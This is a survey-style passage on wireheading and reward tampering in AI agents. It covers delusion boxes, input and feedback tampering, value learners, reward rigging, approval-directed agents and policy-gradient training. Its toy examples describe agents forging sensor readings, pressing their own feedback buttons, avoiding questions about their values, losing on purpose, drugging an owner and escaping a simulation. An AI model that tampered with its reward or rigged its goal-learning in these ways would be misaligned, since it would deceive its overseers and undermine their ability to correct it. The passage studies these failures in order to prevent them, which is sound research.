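The specification is necessary because the designer has to write the goal before the model exists. Hibbard's example is a function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find what corresponds to John Smith in its model, and then what corresponds to his health. The specification might contain text, images or sounds to help the agent do this.

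### Hibbard's first example

Hibbard tests the idea in a tiny world with three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, and false otherwise, but this result is flipped with probability 0.01. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$.

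The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it replace both values it sees with any values it chooses by setting an action variable $b$ to true. Its specification is to make another action variable, $a$, equal to the environment variable it doesn't observe. It scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

During training the agent has to discover that a third variable exists. Its two observations usually run through a cycle of seven steps, which two true-or-false variables can't produce on their own because they have only four combinations. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so something outside the agent must have kept changing in the meantime. Hibbard used a program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the pattern. He argues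 from this that an agent with enough training is very likely to learn them, though coincidences could still mislead it.

Once the agent has this model and its mature utility function, it won't set $b$ to true (Proposition 3). It scores well only if it can guess $r$, and its model predicts that forged observations would hide $s$ and $v$, making its later guesses worse.

Hibbard's rules determine the loss, though he doesn't calculate it. Since $r$ is just the previous value of $s$, an agent that keeps watching always knows $r$ and scores 1 at every step. If it uses the box once, it has to infer the $s$ it missed, which it gets right with probability 0.99, so it loses 0.01 on average. If it leaves the box on, the errors accumulate. Its best guess is right about 96% of the time after seven steps and about 72% after seventy, and its accuracy eventually approaches 50%.

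In his second example, the goal concerns a variable $s$ that the agent observes directly unless it switches on the delusion box. Two other variables act as a clock, so that $s$ keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 when the action it chose one step earlier equals $s$. It can predict $s$ on three steps out of four and has an even chance of guessing it on the other, so it averages 0.875. With the delusion box always on, it averages 0.5.

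Changing this goal while keeping the same world and delusion box shows what the model contributes. If the function compared the action with what the agent *sees* instead of with $s$, the agent could make the box display whatever it had just chosen and score 1 every time. It would then prefer the box, because 1 is better than 0.875.

### Limits of the model-based approach

Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown this for two examples and hasn't proved it for any broad class of agents. His general reason is that these agents need accurate estimates of the world to score well, so they have to keep observing it. That reason fits his examples closely because in both the agent's whole job is to guess a variable. The cleaning robot's job is different. It has no reason to believe that covering its camera makes the room clean, so it gains nothing by taping over the lens. But it loses by taping only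 if it cleans worse when it can't see, so a robot that could clean equally well in the dark would be indifferent.

The same indifference appears if the world is deterministic and the agent has learned it perfectly. If the 0.01 in the first example were 0, the agent could calculate $r$ forever without looking. Hibbard notes that its utility function would then place no higher value on continued observation. The indifference is harmless while the model is exactly right. But if the agent wrongly believes its model is perfect and covers its camera, it can no longer discover the error.

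The match between specification and model can also fail, because the model might contain nothing that fits or several things that do. The agent then either fails or keeps searching. Hibbard's approach can't work if the designer knows nothing about the environment, since the designer then has nothing to specify. He expects designers of machines for the physical world to know enough, but he doesn't explain how the matching would work. In a short later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard concedes that the agent needs an accurate model. He adds that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious failures than wireheading, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook the pistol on his table for a hair dryer.

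That is true of large errors, but a model can be good enough to handle pistols and hair dryers and still be wrong about what the designer meant by "clean".

### Tampering with the input

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish falsifying observations from changing the reward function. They call the first "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

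A definition of input tampering has to allow for ordinary changes in what a sensor picks up, because a robot that turns its head also changes the picture. Everitt and colleagues base theirs on the relationship between the task-relevant features of the world and the observation that the reward function receives. The designer expects this relationship to vary within some range, and an agent tampers with its input if it pushes the relationship outside that range. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) adopts the same classification and counts a hidden observation as tampering, as well as a falsified report.

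This account also explains why the earlier remedy, judging plans with the current reward function, doesn't carry over. A reward function takes a string of bits, so a planner can keep the current function and query it with any picture it imagines. The process that turns the room into a picture takes a state of the world as its input, so nobody can query it in the same way.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent now sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens. A fifth fake clears the view. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fakes and walking to the goal area without bringing any real diamonds.

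Sharing a camera with its reward function partly restrains the agent in this set-up from falsifying its observations, because it may need the camera to see where it is going. This restraint would disappear if the reward function had its own camera. For example, a cleaning robot whose reward box used a separate ceiling camera could cover that camera without blocking its own view.

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. The first makes the reward depend on the full history of actions and observations, which they identify with Dewey's observation-utility maximisation. They show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the grid, it would reward an agent for taking one step up and one to the right and then stopping. This function is close to $u^\pi$, under which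 a brick counted as an observation-utility maximiser, and it has the same weakness. Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer who knew the right steps could program them directly. The proof shows that Dewey's well-designed $U$ exists, but it doesn't help anyone find a useful one.

The second remedy is a more general form of Hibbard's. The agent summarises its history as a belief state, which the reward function takes as input instead of the pictures. This doesn't make any new tasks possible, because a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. But it lets the reward function judge plans using everything the agent knows when it makes them.

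The reward function still has to match the way the model encodes the summary. Suppose the robot's model stores its beliefs as two numbers, the probability that the room is clean followed by the probability that it is dirty, and the reward function returns the first. A room that is probably clean appears as (0.9, 0.1) and scores 0.9. If further training produces a model that stores the numbers in the opposite order, the same room scores 0.1, and a room that is probably dirty scores higher.

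An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its predictive model, even against an update that would improve its predictions, unless the reward function changes to match. An agent that plans as if its current model will choose all its later actions can avoid that motive. The same choice between considering and ignoring future changes arose for corrections to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the second agent solves the input problem, provided the reward function can correctly determine from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has done the task.

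The agent also needs beliefs about the real diamonds, but a model that learns only to predict observations need not track them unless they affect some future observation. In the grid they do, because the agent starts with a clear view and can always restore it. If the fake diamonds were there from the start and never came off, the agent could not learn from experience to tell them from real ones.

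### Teaching a goal by example

An environmental goal is a goal about the state of the world rather than the state of the agent's sensors. Hibbard assumed that a designer could specify one. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) considers how an agent might learn one from examples, using the case of a machine meant to build bridges.

Demski divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that an agent which predicts its reward will interfere with whatever supplies it. Judging plans by the current function solves this. The hard problem arises when the function has to depend on something the agent can manipulate, such as how much a person likes a plan. The delusion box can pose either problem. A box that forges the reward entry is useless to an agent whose function ignores that entry, but one that forges evidence about the bridge, or about what people think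 of it, can still deceive an agent that judges every plan by its current function.

Suppose we train a classifier on recordings of successful and unsuccessful bridge-building and use it to score the agent's observations. The agent can get a high score by showing its own camera a video of a bridge being built. We could add recordings of such tricks as negative examples, but we can't think of all of them in advance. The problem also gets worse if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

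Demski's second approach resembles Hibbard's. The agent learns a model of the world only by trying to predict well, and a separate classifier learns to recognise bridge-building in the states of that model. An agent that thinks up a new trick with a television would reject it for the right reason, because the plan doesn't involve a physical bridge. If the agent's picture of the world changes fundamentally, say from solid objects to atoms, the classifier can relearn the goal from the original examples.

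Another concept, "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system", fits those examples at least as well, because it matches every label in the training data by definition. If the labellers made 10 mistakes in 1,000 examples, the concept we want fits 990 of them and the unwanted one fits all 1,000. More examples can't fix this, because a counterexample would have to be a situation that people labelled both as a bridge and as not a bridge.

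The model-based function protects the agent from false pictures, but the designer's examples still have to identify the right thing in the model. One reader commented on the post that such an agent might learn the category of things that make a person include them among the examples. It might then create stimuli that overwhelm the person's judgement. Demski shared the intuition that a small clarification should be enough, but thought that such problems seem to require a change in how the agent gets its feedback.

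In Demski's third approach, people evaluate the agent's hypotheses about the goal. They might classify invented cases of bridge-building in worlds with nobody to label anything. These cases fit the intended concept but not the unwanted one. But the agent would have to explain its model in terms that people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores whether training could instead exploit the oddness of sensor tampering. A model ordinarily predicts coherent sensor readings because the sensors reflect a coherent world, but under tampering it predicts them because someone designed the false readings to look coherent. The predicted readings may be identical in both cases, so a method of this kind would have to detect the difference in how the model arrives at them.

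## Agents uncertain of their own utility function

Demski's bridge-building machine had to learn its goal from people's examples, so it had no finished utility function with which to judge its plans. The argument that an agent gains nothing by tampering with its reward box assumes that the agent has such a function. Without one, the agent's actions may affect what it later counts as success, and a capable agent will foresee this.

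### Dewey's value learner

A designer who can't write down the right utility function could give the agent several candidates and let its experience decide between them. Dewey, in *Learning What to Value*, calls such an agent a value learner. It chooses

$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}}P(yx_{\le m}\mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)\sum_U U(yx_{\le m})\,P(U\mid yx_{\le m})$$

The outer sum is the same as for any observation-utility maximiser. The inner sum scores an imagined history with every candidate function $U$ and weights each score by the probability that $U$ is the right function given that history. If a cleaning robot imagines a future in which its owner tells it to wash the windows, it scores that future mostly by the state of the windows.

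Value learning seems to contradict the principle that an agent should judge plans by the utility function it has now. *Value learners & wireheading* shows why a value learner can't simply use its present mixture of goals. A drone is delivering a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can check which before it flies. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.1. By the drone's present half-and-half mixture, flying to either place is worth 0.5 and checking first is worth 0.4, so it would fly without checking. If it instead scores each future with the beliefs it would hold in that future, checking first is worth 0.9.

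The contradiction is only apparent, because the drone's beliefs about the goal change according to a fixed rule for getting from a history to those beliefs. Since the inner sum depends only on the history, we can treat it as one function, $\bar U(h)=\sum_U U(h)P(U\mid h)$. The post also notes that a rule that changes utility functions according to the history "just gives you back a utility function".

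A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser for $\bar U$, and it has no more reason to overwrite $\bar U$ than the cleaning robot had to rewire its box. It could still have reason to bring about histories that $\bar U$ scores too highly.

### Forcing the answer

Dewey claims that a value learner with coherent probabilities can't deliberately make one of its candidate utility functions more likely to be right. We can test this with a robot whose owner wants either the windows washed or the floor swept, with equal probability. The robot can score at most 0.4 for washing the windows and 1.0 for sweeping the floor. It scores 0 for doing the wrong job. The owner will press one of two buttons to say which job she wants.

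If the robot waits for her answer, it expects a utility of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.7. It could instead press the "floor" button itself. If its learning rule treats any press as evidence of what she wants, the robot becomes certain that its goal is the floor and expects 1.0. If the rule takes account of who pressed the button, the robot remains as uncertain as before. Its best plan after pressing is to sweep anyway, with an expected utility of 0.5.

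| Plan | Rule that trusts any press | Rule that checks who pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the owner's answer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Press "floor" | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Under a rule between these two, a robot that has pressed the button itself might assign probability $q$ to "floor" being correct. Cheating is worth $q$, so the robot cheats if $q$ is above 0.7. If the best score on windows were only 0.1, the value of asking, and so the threshold, would drop to 0.55.

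For every action $a$ and function $U$, the robot's beliefs have to satisfy

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\,P(U\mid h)=P(U\mid a)=P(U)$$

The first equality, between the robot's average later belief and its present estimate, removed the gain from taping over the camera. It holds if the robot learns and plans with the same beliefs, as coherence requires. It fails if the robot trusts any press, because the robot then expects to become certain of "floor" while its present estimate is 0.5.

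Dewey's claim needs both equalities. The second requires that the right function not depend on what the robot does, and coherence can't guarantee that. Suppose the designer defines the right job as the one whose button is down at noon. A robot that presses "floor" is then justified in believing that its goal is the floor, and its probabilities are coherent, even though it has chosen its own goal.

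### Refusing to ask

An agent can also steer its learning by avoiding a question. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them, and gives each goal a probability of 0.5. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Its utility is the number of cakes if the first goal is right and the number of deaths if the second is, and it can ask which is right.

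The naive version judges its later actions by its present mixture, which is the mistake the drone had to avoid. If it asks and learns that cake is right, it will bake one cake, which the mixture values at 0.5. If it learns that death is right, it will cause three deaths, which the mixture values at 1.5. So asking is worth 1 on average. Not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. With Dewey's formula, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent would ask.

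But suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, the result will be one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so even the corrected agent avoids asking. Free information can't lower the expected utility of an ordinary Bayesian agent, which means this one must be forming its beliefs incorrectly. If it knows that a source it trusts would say "cake", it should already value cake.

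Armstrong calls the missing requirement "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the average of its later probabilities for a utility function must equal its present probability. The agent can still learn. Asking an honest question can move the probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided the agent considers both outcomes equally likely beforehand.

If cake were the easier option, the same faulty agent would have a strong incentive to ask. Armstrong lists ways it might get the answer it favoured, such as asking people leading questions, waiting until they were tired, or bribing them.

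Conservation on average is too weak to stop the agent from avoiding information about its values. In another version of the problem, the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and it will find out whether cake or death is the easy one before it acts. It expects a utility of 1.5, because it will make three of the easy thing and has an even chance of that being the moral option. Now a reliable source offers to tell it whether the moral option is the easy one or the hard one, and the agent foresees that the answer will be "the hard one". After hearing this, it would make one of the hard thing, for a utility of 1, so it would rather not hear it. Cake and death each keep a 0.5 probability of being the moral option whether or not it listens, so the average is conserved.

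Armstrong therefore requires conservation to hold given any fact. If death is the easy option, listening would lower the probability that death is right from 0.5 to 0. An agent that satisfies the stronger requirement already sets this probability to 0 in that case, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen.

### Rigging and influencing

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, separate two properties that a learning process might have. It is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment $\mu$ settles which reward function is right, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

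$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Their running example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1. The process is the same throughout, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's beliefs | The learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Uninfluenceable |
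| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the middle case, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so choosing whom to ask can't change the average. But if the parents disagree, the career depends on which one the child asks, and nothing about the family determines which career is right.

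Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. Each reward function is equally likely whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent has an incentive to swap, because it would then be rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The swap also violates Armstrong's stronger requirement, because if the coin lands heads, swapping certainly changes the reward function.

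A riggable process can lead to stranger behaviour. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either career's reward function, the child still asks her because this gives a total of 9 instead of 1. The choice is a loss under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

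They also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every complete history. This gives limited reassurance, because the construction can need very odd reward functions. In a family where both parents say banker, for instance, the reward function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The two processes also have the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent would still lose its games on purpose. An agent can't steer an uninfluenceable process, but the designer may have connected the wrong reward functions to the environments.

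### What the mother would have said

Armstrong and colleagues can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a hypothetical. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope. The agent can't affect a reward that somebody wrote an hour ago, but if somebody will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own. In the hypothetical version, the agent maximises the reward that somebody *would have* written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put a note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from the note about what would otherwise have been there.

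Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The standard agent gives each career equal weight until it asks a parent, and it accepts the answer of the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent pursues the career the mother would have named if the agent had walked straight to her, which the researchers take as the correct goal. They trained each agent 1,000 times in each set-up with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error.

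| Parents' answers | Standard agent's best plan | Value it expects | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear something it already knows, because its reward function changes only when it hears it. In the second row, it avoids hearing what it already knows, because half of the banker's reward is worth more to it than all of the doctor's. This is the same behaviour as that of the agent that wouldn't ask about cake, but here a learning algorithm found it, whereas the cake example was worked out on paper. In the third row, the agent would do well if the father's answers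 were as reliable as the mother's, but the two disagree half the time.

The counterfactual agent needs an accurate model of what would have happened, and somebody has to define "asking" and "mother" for it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out rigging, the designers must settle a great deal in advance, which makes it hard to let people change their minds.

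### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the convenience of an ordinary reward signal. A person or program that knows the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state of the world $s$ and sends out the reward $u^*(s)$. The agent receives a reward $r$, which equals $u^*(s)$ unless it has tampered with its sensor, and treats it as evidence about $u^*$. The model covers one action and one reward. The value of an action is

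$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

$B$ contains the agent's predictions about states and rewards, and $C$ contains its beliefs about which utility function is the true one. The unconstrained agent, U-VRL, takes the action with the highest $V$.

An agent that treats reward as evidence about its unknown utility function can tamper as readily as a reward-output maximiser. Suppose it receives reward $r$ in state $s$ and rules out every utility function that gives $s$ a different value. The average over the remaining functions is then $r$, so $V(a)$ reduces to the expected reward. The agent therefore maximises the reward it was supposed to use only as evidence.

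In a chess example, U-VRL gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values losing at +1. Both value a neutral position at 0. The agent could lose deliberately and rig its sensor to read 1. Only the second function gives a lost game the value 1, so the agent would take the rigged reading as proof that losing was the goal all along. It therefore values this plan at 1, above the 0 of a neutral position, and loses on purpose.

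The constrained agent, CP-VRL, considers only "consistency-preserving" actions. After such an action, the two sets of beliefs must agree about every reward, in every state the action might lead to:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The plan to lose and fix the sensor's reading at 1 fails this test. Under $B$, the reading is certain to be 1, but under $C$, there is only a 1/3 chance that a lost game is worth 1. Without tampering, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

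The main theorem is short. When $B$ and $C$ agree about the reward, averaging the agent's later beliefs over the possible rewards gives back its present beliefs $C(u)$, and the value becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent no longer uses the reward to value plans, so it can't gain by forging it. It can still learn about its utility function from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change your belief about whether there is any, but seeing some should.

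With this constraint, the designer doesn't need to list forbidden tricks or check the agent's memory to find out whether it has altered a sensor. The constraint also works for the two buttons. If the robot plans to press "floor" itself, it is certain that the answer will be "floor" but gives only a 0.5 chance that this is what the owner wants, so the constraint rules the plan out.

Having the agent maximise the final formula directly would interfere with learning. If $C(u)$ stayed fixed, the agent would never learn. If it updated $C(u)$ after each reward and judged every plan by the current version, then, like the naive cake-or-death agent, it would have a reason to avoid learning, or even to remove its ability to learn, so that its later selves kept its present goals.

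Everitt and Hutter tested both kinds of agent in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, or always read −3 or always read 3. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The CP-VRL agent derived its beliefs about ten possible utility functions from two states where the experimenters knew the sensor was accurate. Under most parameter settings, the constraint then allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor. This confirms the theorem in a world where someone could identify two such states at the start.

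The exact equality looks fragile. Suppose the cleaning robot's experience of people leads it to predict that the owner will answer "floor" with probability 0.6, but its beliefs about her goal still say 0.5. An honest question then fails the test, and the robot isn't allowed to ask. The designer could tolerate differences of up to 0.1, but then a robot that could nudge the probability of her answering "floor" from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the value of asking from 0.7 to 0.76. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much approximation the result can tolerate and how to extend it to agents that act more than once.

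### Feedback tampering

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use "feedback tampering" to mean an agent's influence on how its reward function is trained or updated. In their example, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that always gives the maximum reward.

The agents in the earlier comparison either resisted updates or ignored them when planning. An uninfluenceable learner can plan for an update without trying to control it, and the paper describes two ways to build one.

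A *direct learner* tries to maximise the reward function the user intends, and treats the user's feedback as evidence about that function. Under assumptions like those made for the agents that planned ahead for changes, its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, it goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's update is trustworthy. The agent that ignored future changes was corrected only because the user stood on the shortest path.

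The other kind maximises the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes updates can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it can start collecting them straight away.

Both kinds of agent may still have too strong an incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Such an agent isn't trying to change what the user wants, so a condition against steering doesn't exclude it.

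The direct learner also depends heavily on a model of how the user's feedback reflects the user's wishes. The designer has to supply this model, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn it by comparing feedback with them. A common choice is to assume that users pursue their goals more or less rationally, but that doesn't describe feedback the agent has corrupted. The rule of trusting any button press was also a model of feedback, and it would be accurate as long as only the owner pressed buttons.

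The counterfactual agent can learn its model, provided users respond to the safe policy as they do to the agent's actual behaviour. However, it may disregard a genuine correction. For example, if the safe policy for the robot that threw away its owner's letters is to stand still, then under that policy no letters would have gone missing and the owner wouldn't have noticed the fault. The robot could conclude that she would never have installed the new function, and carry on as before. A direct learner can make a similar mistake if it wrongly judges a correction to be uninformative.

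Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this with their earlier design by making the agent ignore future changes to the learning process. The owner could then replace a faulty process with one that outputs whatever function she has installed, and the robot would have no reason to stop her.

*Value learners & wireheading* similarly suggests that the agent predict updates to its goal using a model that leaves out the influence of its own actions. The post compares this to "doublethink", because the agent may know that it can influence the updates. It also proposes testing any design by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. Even a system with a task as harmless as learning to recognise handwritten 9s from people's labels can fail this test.

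According to the post, value learners look unpromising in practice because they work poorly when approximated. Dewey's formula requires the agent to look ahead to the end of its life. An agent that can only look ten steps ahead will want its next version to look nine steps ahead, and the one after that eight, so that they all work towards the same deadline. The approximation brings back a conflict between present and future goals that the full formula had removed.

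### A goal that takes too long to compute

An agent can have the complete definition of its utility function and still not know what utility the function assigns to a given outcome. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply but hasn't yet multiplied 7,919 by 6,841 has all the information needed for the answer but can only guess its middle digits. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows is called logical uncertainty. More calculation can remove it without new observations.

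Demski's post "Stable Pointers to Value" shows how this can let an agent influence a goal that nobody can edit. His example is an AI whose goal is to do whatever an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best, a proposal known as coherent extrapolated volition. The AI can't simulate a whole society, so it reasons about what the society would probably conclude.

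Suppose the imaginary people realise that they exist only to advise the real world. To understand that world, they build a simulation of it that contains an exact copy of the AI. The copy runs the same program on the same inputs, so it does whatever the real AI does. Suppose also that the copy can break out of the simulation and take control of the society's deliberations.

The real AI can now reason that if it decides to break out, its copy will too, and the society will endorse whatever the copy likes. Suppose that, if left alone, the society is equally likely to endorse a hard goal, with a best score of 0.4, or an easy one, with a best score of 1.0, as before. An AI that doesn't interfere with the deliberation, and works out the verdict before acting, expects a score of 0.7. If it tries to break out, it might waste effort worth 0.05 in the real world, but the society will certainly endorse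 the easy goal, so the plan is worth 0.95.

The AI judges both plans by its current function and never alters the definition. Its probabilities are coherent, because if it decides to break out, the society would indeed endorse the easy goal. The first equality in the condition for value learners holds, but the second fails. The right function depends on what the AI does, as it did when the designer defined it by the position of a button. Here, however, no designer chose the dependence, and it would be hard to notice in advance.

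The designers could hope that the imaginary society never builds a copy of the AI. Demski would rather not rely on what people might do in a thought experiment. He proposes that the AI ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function, and act as if it could affect only the real world. If $v_U(a)$ is the score the AI expects from action $a$ when $U$ is the right function, the proposal replaces the first of these sums with the second:

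$$\sum_U P(U\mid a)\,v_U(a)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_U P(U)\,v_U(a)$$

Breaking out now leaves the hard and easy goals equally likely, so it is worth 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. The AI therefore leaves the society alone. Demski describes this as a solution in the style of Armstrong's indifference methods.

He also points out that it resembles causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what the action causes. The main alternative, evidential decision theory, evaluates an action by what one should expect after learning that the agent took it. The real AI's decision causes nothing in an imaginary society, but it is excellent evidence of what the copy there does. The imaginary society's incentives can therefore sway an evidential reasoner but not a causal one.

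Causal reasoning has a well-known problem when an agent interacts with copies of itself. If two copies each choose whether to cooperate, a causal reasoner treats the other's choice as fixed and defects, so both do worse than if they had cooperated. Demski's proposal doesn't necessarily have this problem. The second sum holds only the probabilities of the utility functions fixed, so the AI could still take account of real copies when it calculates $v_U(a)$.

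It is harder to specify which influence the AI should ignore. If it spends another hour thinking about the society, its estimate of the verdict will change, and it has to count that as a benefit or it would never think. So it has to ignore its influence on the verdict but take into account its influence on how well it knows the verdict. With a physical button, we can draw arrows to show what affects what, but there is no agreed way to do this for the result of a calculation that contains the agent. Like the agents in *Embedded Agency*, Demski's AI is part of the world it reasons about, and it is also part of its own goal.

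### A goal held by a person

Judging plans with the current reward box solves only what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. His hard problem is clearest when a person judges the agent's success, because the designer wants the agent to satisfy that person without making them easier to satisfy.

Demski again applies the use-mention distinction. We have some idea how to build a machine that maximises whatever people will *call* good, but we don't know how to build one that maximises what is good by their standards. He doubts that Dewey's value learner is enough, since it isn't obvious how to set up the uncertainty correctly. With the two buttons, for example, the learning rule has to distinguish the owner's wishes from every signal the robot could produce in her place, and the designer has to write that rule without being able to check it against her wishes.

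Part of the difficulty is that people want things they can't directly observe. *The Pointers Problem*, a post that takes its name from Demski's, models a human as an agent whose utility depends on latent variables, which are quantities in the human's model of the world that the human infers rather than sees. For example, an owner may want a healthy home, where "healthy" is part of her own model of germs, damp and dust. To serve her, the robot has to find what "healthy" corresponds to in its own model, which may divide the world up differently. The post concludes that the conceptual difficulty lies in pointing to the right things in the robot's model rather than in the values themselves.

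Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents avoid this translation by leaving the judgement to a human overseer. The agent takes the action that the overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. Demski sees this as an attempt to turn the hard problem into the easy one by using the human as the reward box.

Let $H_t$ be the judgement of the cleaning robot's owner on day $t$. A robot that wants her to be pleased in future maximises the sum of $H_t$ over the coming days, which it could raise by putting a drug in her coffee that makes every room look lovely to her. An approval-directed robot evaluates that plan with $H_1$, her judgement today. She rates it very low, just as the unaltered box gave a low score to the plan to rewire it.

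The owner is a much worse reward box than a circuit, though. A robot can privately run a circuit on every future it imagines without changing the circuit, but the owner has to judge each plan from a description the robot writes. If the robot considers 1,000 plans and she badly misjudges only 1% of them, some of those ten may be plans she wrongly finds wonderful, and a robot that picks the highest-rated plan will tend to pick one of these. Explaining a plan can also change her mind about what she wants, so the robot may have influenced the rating.

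The owner doesn't have time to rate 1,000 plans, so the robot would have to predict her ratings. If it learns to predict them from her past answers, it depends on feedback it can influence. Demski notes that human judgement might remain hard to compute even for a machine that had learned every detail of a person's preferences. The robot would then be logically uncertain about its own utility function. If the owner would consider what the robot was likely to do next when rating a plan, the robot's choice would help determine the rating it was trying to predict.

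Demski doesn't claim to have a solution. With a reward-output maximiser, he says, a designer could keep punishing each new way of manipulating the reward, or distort the agent's beliefs so that it thinks manipulation is impossible. Having the agent judge plans with its current reward box makes both measures unnecessary, but he knows of no comparable change for an agent whose goal is defined by what someone else wants.

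## Whether the distinction fits trained systems

Dewey defines his reinforcement learner as maximising expected reward and his observation-utility maximiser as picking the best of all possible plans. But engineers build most capable systems by training them, and we can't infer from a definition what the training has produced. A trained reinforcement learner may not aim at reward at all. And a planner that did search for the plan that scores highest on its current reward box might be less safe than the argument so far suggests.

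### What a reward does during training

In the family of training methods called policy gradients, which includes the algorithms REINFORCE and PPO, the policy is usually a neural network. It gives each action $a$ in a situation $s$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. In the simplest version, the training algorithm responds to an action that earned reward $r$ with the update

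$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Changing $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient makes the same action more likely in the same situation. The reward, multiplied by a small constant $\alpha$, determines how large the change is. The formula does not require the network to predict the reward, or even to receive it as an input.

The ten-day cleaning robot needed no experience of rewiring its box. It did so because it predicted a reward of 9 for rewiring and 8 for not rewiring. Training doesn't push a policy-gradient robot towards rewiring until it has rewired the box and collected the reward. If its untrained network would rewire the box in one episode out of 100,000, a run of 1,000 episodes has a 99% chance of ending without any rewiring. By the end of such a run, the algorithm will have made mopping very likely, even though rewiring would earn more.

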